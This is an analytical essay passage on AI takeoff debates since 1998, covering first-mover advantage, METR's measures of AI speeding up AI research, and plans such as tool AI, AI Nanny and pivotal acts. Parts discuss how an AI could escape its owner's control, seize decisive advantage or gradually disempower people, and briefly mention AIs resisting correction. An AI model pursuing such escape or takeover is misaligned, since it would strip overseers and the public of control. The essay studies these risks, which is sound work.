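On the Extropians email list (1998), Hanson objected that the model did not fit the past. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the time hardware took to double in speed had not shortened to match. He also doubted that hiring twice as many computer engineers would halve the time they needed. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology and better quality of thought. He wrote that he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow an hour to a year later.

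Hanson was asking how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. People who study AI progress are still trying to estimate that in 2026.

### The debate of 2008

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can undercut nearly every industry in the world. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience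 the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. The team then lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a team with a brilliant idea and a head start still lacks most of them.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. In his view, better software helped the engineers a little, but their progress depended mostly on their brains, which software could not improve. An AI's output could go directly into a better AI. He called this property "recursivity" and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

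Yudkowsky relied heavily on human evolution, as he had in 2006 when he compared people with chimpanzees. Evolution produced the difference between them by the same slow process as before, so a modest change in the design of a mind can apparently have enormous results. People have since invented farming, science and computers, but have never been able to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains. He expected an AI that could make equivalent changes to itself to improve much faster than human civilisation had.

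Hanson thought that at most three bursts of mutual improvement had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy, and he compared the next one with the rise of humans, farming and industry. The winners of the later transitions shared more of the gains. Farmers and factory owners could copy their neighbours, whereas the earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

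In work from 1998, he had considered an economy that doubled in a month to a year, compared with roughly twenty years now. Both men therefore expected extraordinary change, and disagreed mainly about whether it would happen in one place.

Hanson also listed conditions that would widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Gaps grow when success depends on a few crucial design choices or when early wins help a competitor win again. They shrink when competitors share standards, buy from one another or learn one another's secrets. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added two conditions that widen the gap, recursivity and large differences in design. This was the most useful part of the exchange because people can check most of these conditions.

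Both sides had little historical evidence. Hanson relied on three transitions and Yudkowsky on one species, humans. The human case is also better evidence for a threshold than for a first-mover effect among projects, because humans came out ahead as a species made up of thousands of competing groups, and no single tribe took over the world by being the first to talk.

### Returns on thinking

In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the question more exact by using the example of a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and the physicist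 Enrico Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

Fermi's chain reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to cause an average of 1.0006 new fissions per fission, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had worked this out beforehand, but nobody had worked out the equivalent figure for AI, which is how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky called this figure *k* and described three possibilities.

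| Value of *k* | Yudkowsky's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each improvement makes the next much harder, and skilled people remain cheaper than AI |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part |
| Well above 1, without waiting for new chip factories | Explosion | The first system past the threshold rewrites its software, obtains more computers and leaves everyone behind |

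He attributed the middle view roughly to Hanson and favoured the last, again citing evolution as evidence. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that improvements in intelligence do not become drastically harder to find. He admitted that this version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". It also requires comparing the sizes of the two steps, and nobody has a unit for measuring them.

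Yudkowsky asked other researchers to write down their own curves and say which observations would refute them. The proposal was good but came late, thirteen years after he helped found the Singularity Institute. His 2001 arguments against regulation had already assumed an answer to what he now called an open problem.

### The case for gradual takeoff, and a reply

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean world growth of about 19% a year, roughly twice the pace of China's economy during its three-decade boom. His main reason for expecting gradual change was that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably build a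 slightly worse one. That AI will already be very valuable, so companies will invest heavily, and the better version will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

Christiano also responded to the chimpanzee comparison. He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small shift in what it favoured could bring large, easy gains. Companies select for usefulness from the beginning, so they are less likely to miss such gains.

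Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a broader criticism in talks and interviews between 2018 and 2020. He thought the classic arguments pictured a "brain in a box", a machine that goes from unremarkable to superhuman while the rest of the world stays much the same. Self-improvement alone does not lead to this scenario, because AI research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, designing chips and choosing experiments, and machines are likely to take them over one at a time. Garfinkel objected that people had built careers and organisations on arguments that few had examined closely, but he did not conclude that AI was safe.

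Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out a gap in this reasoning in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued by historical analogy that the same lead in time matters more when everyone is progressing faster. An army with weapons thirty years ahead of its enemy's would usually win, but no great power gets that far ahead in ordinary times. If a takeoff packs thirty years of progress into two or three, a project could gain an equivalent advantage with a lead of months or a couple of years. A leader could also extend its lead by reading everyone else's research and keeping its own secret.

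The table shows the effect for two hypothetical projects that improve at the same rate, with one always six months behind. It gives the leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's.

| Time for ability to double | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The gap in capability also grows if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then 3, then 1½, and the follower stays exactly six months behind. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower after 12 months, twice as capable after 18, and almost five times as capable after 22½.

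Kokotajlo's point is therefore arithmetically correct, so evidence for gradual takeoff is not enough to dismiss the first-mover effect. But the example assumes that the follower never catches up by copying. If copying cuts the gap to one month, the leader has only 1.2 times the follower's ability, even when ability doubles every 3.6 months.

### Near rivals and stolen models

In the most direct recent attack on the premise, *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no country would gain by racing to build AGI, an AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. They thought the advantage might depend on the distance between competitors, whereas people who favour a race tend to imagine one level of ability that gives its owner power over everybody below it. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

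They gave several reasons why a leader would struggle to get far enough ahead:

- Spies can steal a finished model, which is a set of computer files. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level can resist a determined and well-funded state, AI companies generally rate two or three.
- Competitors can use a model's answers to train their own, which researchers call distillation.
- If each further advance needs much more data and computing power than the last, catching up is easier than leading.
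- A government that expects an enemy to dominate it may sabotage or bomb the enemy's data centres.

They granted that better algorithms might allow large leads, since each improved AI could find still better algorithms. Their case against racing rested only partly on leads being small. They also thought a race would leave less time for safety research and make war more likely, and that a country could influence whether its rival raced. Their case needs this last point because, in their own table of payoffs, each country gets 1 if both race and a country that holds back alone gets 0, so racing is the better response to a rival that is certain to race. They doubted that either side was certain to race.

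The argument from theft is weaker if progress is fast, because a stolen copy of a model soon falls out of date, and the thief needs many chips to run it. In the sabotage argument, domination becomes less likely only because attacks become more likely. Close competition between companies also does not protect anyone from the accident that Yudkowsky feared most, in which an AI escapes its owner's control, since this could happen at any of the companies if their systems are equally unreliable.

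### What the record has refuted

The idea that a small team could overtake the world with a few brilliant insights has held up poorly. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that a substantial part of the existing internet might supply enough computing power. The leading systems have instead come from companies that spend billions on hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world. Figures in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) imply that its capacity equals that of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips.

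Progress has also been public and fairly steady. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's old estimate was that this horizon doubled every seven months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, although companies had by then completed several training runs much bigger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Christiano had predicted this pattern, in which weaker systems come first and people pay to use them.

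Competitors' designs did not stay very different either. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many problems and was free to download. Hanson was right that information would leak, at least for those years.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right on another question from 2008. Hanson thought a mind needs an enormous amount of detailed knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project that paid people to enter everyday facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought a general learning method would beat such a collection. Today's language models use a general method to learn from an enormous amount of text.

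This counts against one account of how AI would reach its present level, but it doesn't rule out a later jump, since a company could still discover a much more efficient method.

### What it has supported

The feedback loop that Yudkowsky described has begun, though people still direct it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times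 could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that AI agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks OpenAI staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

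In September, OpenAI warned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that faster work on separate tasks need not mean faster progress overall. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, trying to measure the overall effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

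Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, estimated how much help the researchers must be getting. Progress depends on training hardware as well as on better methods, so if hardware grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up:

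2² = 4 and 3² = 9

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated a roughly tenfold speed-up in labour, after allowing for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. This rough calculation partly answers Hanson's 1998 objection. Extra effort does bring extra progress, but much less than proportionally.

Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario is now hard to defend, since it assumed that skilled people would remain cheaper than AI for most mental work and that smarter machines would achieve little more. The evidence does not yet distinguish between his "combustion" and "explosion" scenarios.

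### How large the leads are

By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all selling models of similar ability. These models do not establish whether one company is ahead, because all three have stronger ones that they have not released. METR found a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. Anthropic may be gaining a lead, but METR also suggested that the company's earlier scores might be too low or that its models might be less tuned to the tests.

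Chinese companies, which make the best models that anyone can download, are further behind. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) estimated the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine as the American government and companies cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If ability doubled every 3.6 months, the leader would be 1.8 times as able with a three-month lead and 5.7 times as able with a nine-month lead.

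The gap in hardware is much larger. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000), which is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei was also on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power in total as Nvidia.

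These facts make it possible to apply several of the conditions that Hanson and Yudkowsky listed in 2008.

| Condition | Effect on leads | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors have unequal resources | Increases them | Small differences among the top American companies, very large ones between the United States and China |
| Competitors use different designs | Increases them | Mostly similar designs |
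| A project's output speeds up its own research | Increases them | Clearly happening, and growing |
| Secrets leak | Reduces them | Common until recently, but companies are trying to stop it |
| Competitors depend on the same suppliers | Reduces them | Most advanced chips outside China come from one Taiwanese manufacturer |

Secrecy is the factor changing fastest. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson's argument that leads would be small relied on leaks, so it weakens as companies prevent more of them.

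### What nobody has tested

It is still unclear whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress without ever more chips. Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, concluded in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's findings were strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. The speed-up at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large gain from extra labour, though the shortage could still become severe later. Mowshowitz stressed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) METR's finding that no bottleneck was yet visible.

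AI's weakness at judgement could be a bottleneck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to research, that will limit how fast everything else can go. But companies have good reason to work on this weakness, and the gap could close.

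Nobody knows how large a lead in AI would give its owner control over everyone else. A system that completes tasks three times as long is not three times as powerful in a war, and a country with a better AI would still need factories to make weapons. No government or company has tried to turn a lead in AI into world domination, so there is no case to learn from.

In 2006 Yudkowsky treated the first-mover effect as a fact about possible minds that no vote could change. That may be true of how sharply intelligence can rise. But the size of a lead also depends on who can buy chips, how well companies keep secrets and how fast the whole field is moving, and American export controls have already affected who can buy chips. In the six-month example, slowing every project from a doubling time of 3.6 months to seven months would reduce the value of the lead from 3.2 times to 1.8 times. A slowdown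 would therefore weaken the first-mover effect if it covered all the leading projects, but strengthen it if it covered only the followers.

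## What happened to plans that did not depend on one safe system coming first?

No company has a decisive lead in AI yet. One still might gain one, but people also need plans for a world with many powerful AIs. Several such plans are nearly as old as Friendly AI. Some supporters wanted to hold AIs to a common law or to build machines that advise people without acting. Others wanted to gain time before anyone built a superintelligence.

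### Law, property and trade among many AIs

Hanson expected many AIs of similar power. His October 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values* described a workshop, held after that year's Singularity Summit, where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law mattered more and that they had overlooked it. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy things cheaply and live without fear of robbery, and would care much less about how the natives answered a survey on values.

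He applied the same reasoning to robots. As long as robots are roughly as capable as humans, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, people will live on their savings, like pensioners, and will mainly need the robots to respect their property.

The post did not explain why a powerful robot would obey the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a later LessWrong post, gives a reason that does not depend on robots being kind. Under a working system of law, a very large group commits itself to defending whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority of the powerful, and each recruit risks punishment for listening. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so many of the robbers have to fear being robbed next.

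According to the same post, the protection would fail against an AI more powerful than everyone else combined, because it would need no allies. Three very powerful AIs could also conspire more easily than a million weaker ones. A sharp division between humans and machines would be dangerous too, because robots could rob all the humans without threatening one another. The post therefore favours many kinds of robots and human-machine hybrids, with one legal system for all of them.

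Some critics of the plan compared human workers to horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had made their work worth less than their feed. Trade alone would not save people whose labour was worth that little. Hanson could reply that horses owned nothing, whereas people could own shares in the robot economy, but the plan would then depend on whether the owners could keep what they owned.

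Nobody has tested the plan, since AIs in 2026 cannot own property or sign contracts in their own name, but legal scholars have developed parts of it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed giving AIs the legal right to hold property, make contracts and sue, so that they would gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners order them to.

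### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether a powerful AI had to pursue goals at all. He worked out his alternative with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, in an exchange recorded in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. When Tallinn compared safety research to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

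Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the request or ignore it. A general version would take any request, use a fixed set of data to predict the results of many possible actions, score them, and show the user the best one with an explanation. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always have the machine display the action instead of carrying it out. They could then examine its plans before anyone acted on them, and even ask it how to build a safe agent.

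In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky made the case for tool AI one of his main objections to the Singularity Institute. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing about the idea, in a text that a LessWrong member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, partly conceded the point in the comments on the full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He agreed that the institute had not answered the case for tool AI in "clear argumentative writing".

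In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that a machine cannot examine every possible action, so its shortcuts partly determine which plans it finds. He added that people may be unable to check the result. If the machine proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, no human can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted.

Yudkowsky argued that asking a machine for accurate and understandable advice does not solve the problem. In an example he borrowed from another commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that the instruction to only make suggestions was "just more English" until somebody turned it into safe mathematics, so a team building a tool would need much the same skills as a team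 building a Friendly agent. He added that Good, Minsky and Vinge had not thought of tool AI either, so the institute was hardly negligent for not discussing it.

This was a serious reply to the technical proposal, but it left out Karnofsky's argument about races. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He concluded that the remedy was security measures "aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs".

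Karnofsky reached this conclusion although he believed in a strong first-mover effect. In 2011 he had written that the first unethical person to switch on a powerful tool "probably wins", and that a lead of a week might be enough. This premise had led Yudkowsky away from regulation, but Karnofsky used it to argue for something close to regulation. One commenter on the critique assumed that most readers already knew why "We should just make a law against it" was no solution. The commenter then imagined a student in 2080 with $200 of computing power, a version of the lone hacker from earlier debates.

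Tallinn had foreseen how tools would become agents. Somebody could attach a "trivial 'master' program" that queried the tool for an action, carried it out, and repeated the process. Competing groups would also want to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, programmers published Auto-GPT, which ran the model in such a loop.

That April, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* drew disagreement about who had been right. One contributor thought that "both were fairly wrong", because the new models were far more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but hardly acted on their own. Another expected companies to build agents unless they coordinated to avoid it, and promised to admit a large mistake if the best systems were still basically autocomplete in five years. Just over three years later, companies were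 using agents for tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

Karnofsky was right that a system could have broad abilities without behaving like a determined agent, but his forecast that tools would be the normal form of AI was wrong, largely for the commercial reasons Tallinn gave. The idea returned in 2025, when Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. It could also block an agent's action if it estimated that the risk of harm was too high.

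### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler, who had written about the race for nanotechnology in 1986, later joined the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a version of tool AI for a whole economy, called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected companies to automate AI research one task at a time, until systems could design, train and test other systems on request. Together, these services could do anything a superintelligence could, including create new services. Technology would improve itself very quickly without any single machine having to rewrite its own code or have goals of its own.

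In Drexler's plan, safety would come from limits on each service, such as a defined job, a budget and a deadline. To plan a city, people could have several systems propose designs and others look for faults, then choose a design themselves. Drexler accepted that people could still build dangerous agents, but he thought advanced services could help people prepare for them.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether separate services would be enough. Developers can train a system on millions of short tasks, but not on millions of complete careers as a chief executive. A system that could do such a job would probably learn general skills from other tasks and apply them to it.

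Ngo's doubt has held up well, since the leading companies now use one general model for translation, programming, research and much else. Drexler was right that AI would take over AI research piece by piece. But using one model for everything weakens his safeguard. If a company uses copies of a model to check other copies, they may all miss the same fault. It would have to use differently trained models, or different methods of checking, to get the independent criticism Drexler wanted.

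### A nanny for two hundred years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) accepted much of the familiar case against regulation and expected China and Russia to treat an American halt as an opportunity. But he also thought nobody knew how to build a Friendly superintelligence, so he proposed a weaker machine that would hold back everyone else while people worked on the problem.

Goertzel imagined an "AI Nanny" about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its fixed goals would include reducing disease and scarcity and preventing dangerous technology. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years, it would have to hand power to a more intelligent AI.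 His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

According to LessWrong's page *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the Singularity Institute, replied that a safe nanny would require solutions to most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel found a similar objection "wholly implausible", because a nanny would not have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. That difference is real, but programmers would still have to specify the nanny's goals correctly, which Goertzel admitted was a tough problem without a perfect solution. His partial remedy was to make the nanny open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood, though he conceded that it could misunderstand this instruction too.

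The AI Nanny is also a singleton, so Goertzel's plan replaces one decisive system with another. He acknowledged that either one group would have to install it without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. Governments that could agree to let a machine rule them for 200 years could probably also agree to limit AI directly, and a treaty would be easier to correct if it went wrong.

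Yudkowsky later described a related idea that he called a "pivotal act", in which a group would use a limited AI for one large action that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) was destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips that run AI, although he did not recommend doing exactly that. A pivotal act avoids two centuries of rule by machine, but it still requires a powerful AI that does what its builders intend on the first attempt.

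### Enhancing people first

Vinge listed human enhancement as a separate way to reach the Singularity, and Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. According to Goertzel, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis objected that the human part of such a hybrid would soon be irrelevant, because a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than all human brains combined. Enhancement could also make people better at building dangerous AI, unless it improved their judgement as much as their engineering skill.

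The most damaging objection to human enhancement was that it would take too long. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by up to about 11.5 points, if scientists understood the relevant genes well enough. A child conceived this way in 2026 would not start a research career until the late 2040s. Brain implants already let some paralysed people control computers, but they have not made healthy people more intelligent. The length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, now doubles every few months.

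In 1999 Yudkowsky ruled out uploading because he expected it to arrive too late. But by January 2024, according to his institute, he and its president, Nate Soares, thought humanity should first enhance its own intelligence and then leave the design of safe superintelligence to the smarter people this produced. This plan, once an alternative to delaying AI, now makes sense only if governments stop AI development for decades.

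### Which parts of the plans survived

No plan belongs wholly under "refuted", "absorbed" or "undeveloped", because critics usually defeated one part of it and ignored another.

| Plan | Refuted or badly weakened | Absorbed under another name | Left undeveloped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law among many AIs | Reliance on trade alone | Property rights for AIs, law-following agents | How weak humans would keep their influence over the law |
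| Tool AI | The forecast that companies would mostly build tools | Scientist AI | Ways to stop people turning tools into agents |
| Comprehensive AI Services | The forecast of many separate, specialised systems | Limits on each agent's task and permissions | Ways to keep the checking systems independent |
| AI nanny | The hope of avoiding most of the Friendly AI problem | Pivotal acts | A reliable way to correct or remove it |
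| Human enhancement | The hope of keeping pace with AI | Enhancement during a long halt | A schedule that connects the biology to the halt |

The last column is mostly questions about institutions, as one would expect from a group made up largely of programmers and philosophers.

### Dangers without a decisive machine

Focusing on one system also affects which dangers people prepare for. Yudkowsky's majoritarian case of 2006 allowed for dangers from many systems, but few people in the early circle studied them.

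*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, sorted problems by whether one or several people give the instructions and whether one or several AIs carry them out. Much safety research concerned one person and one machine. With several of each, the result could be a disaster even if every AI obeyed its owner. For example, two armies' automated defences could react to each other and start a war that neither government wants.

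Even without such interactions, numbers matter. Suppose that 100 developers each have an independent 1% chance of releasing an AI that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the first developer's machine could contain all the others, its 1% risk would make up almost all of the total. If it could not, making one project perfectly safe would lower the total risk by less than half a percentage point. It would then be better to raise standards across the industry, which requires common rules, shared safety methods and ways for rival developers to coordinate. Critch and Krueger also called for research on how groups of people can instruct an AI together.

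Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms gradually weaken a society. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in elections, automated attacks might repeatedly shut down hospitals, and mass unemployment might empty the treasury. A country might survive each of these but then collapse in a war or epidemic that it could once have withstood.

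On this view, work on fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks is partly work on existential risk, and somebody has to monitor how the harms combine. But societies also repair themselves, which weakens the argument. To show that a particular harm contributes to existential risk, its supporters need evidence that the damage builds up faster than people can undo it and could become permanent.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could gradually lose influence even if nobody loses control of any particular AI system. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work, a government can raise money and keep order without its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose to faster rivals. Each step in replacing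 people with AI can be legal and profitable.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's pensioners, whose savings are safe only while courts and police protect them. People with loyal AI advisers might see the danger and still be unable to vote to stop it, because an adviser cannot force a government to hold a fair election. A company that understands the danger may also be unable to slow down alone. Because making each AI obey its owner would not be enough, Kulveit and colleagues wanted people to measure human influence over the economy and the state, limit AI's part in some decisions, and strengthen democratic control before they need it.

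Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report in *AI going rogue?* that peer-reviewed research on existential risk has rarely considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications, leaving 81 after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. The search predates *Gradual Disempowerment* and excluded the blogs and reports in which much of the field publishes.

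### The dispute over present harms

Bareis and colleagues went further, arguing that speculation about runaway AI hinders regulation of the harm AI already does. A related complaint is that this speculation has obscured ordinary safety engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that focusing on existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extreme predictions against safety measures in general.

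To find out what safety researchers study, they searched the same two databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The search, which they completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven.

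They sorted the papers by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors that occur when data are corrupted or unusual. An example would be a vision system that misreads a dirty road sign. The other types, from more to less common, were:

- lack of monitoring;
- system misspecification, where the system's design does not match what people need;
- lack of control enforcement;
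- unsafe exploration, where a machine does damage while learning by trial and error;
- adversarial attacks, where somebody alters an input to fool the system;
- non-stationary distributions, where the world changes after training;
- undesirable behaviour, which includes an AI that resists correction.

So the type closest to the early circle's fears was the least common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues older engineering work to make aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe, and that the field should welcome people with a range of motives.

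The review is good evidence that this work exists, but weaker evidence that existential risk overshadowed it. The search word "robust" favours papers on noise and attacks, and the authors acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the work on extreme risk appears. They also found that publications increased since 2016, so any overshadowing did not stop the engineering work from growing. Showing that it would have grown faster without the overshadowing would require evidence about grants, jobs or how officials spent their time.

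*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In the paper's reconstruction, such talk draws attention away by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leading companies and politicians to concentrate on the future.

They found several links in this chain unsupported. Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that rise more simply than fear of extinction does. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Executives signed the best-known public statement about extinction, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society.

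One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so independent evidence is useful. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They found that reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and that people were still more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

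Public concern can grow in both directions at once, but legislators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so the experiments do not rule out displacement among them. Displacement was most likely in the early circle, where the Singularity Institute had only a few researchers. The time they spent on the mathematics of a self-improving agent left less for studying how to keep a tool from becoming one.

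## How did the assumption enter academic research?

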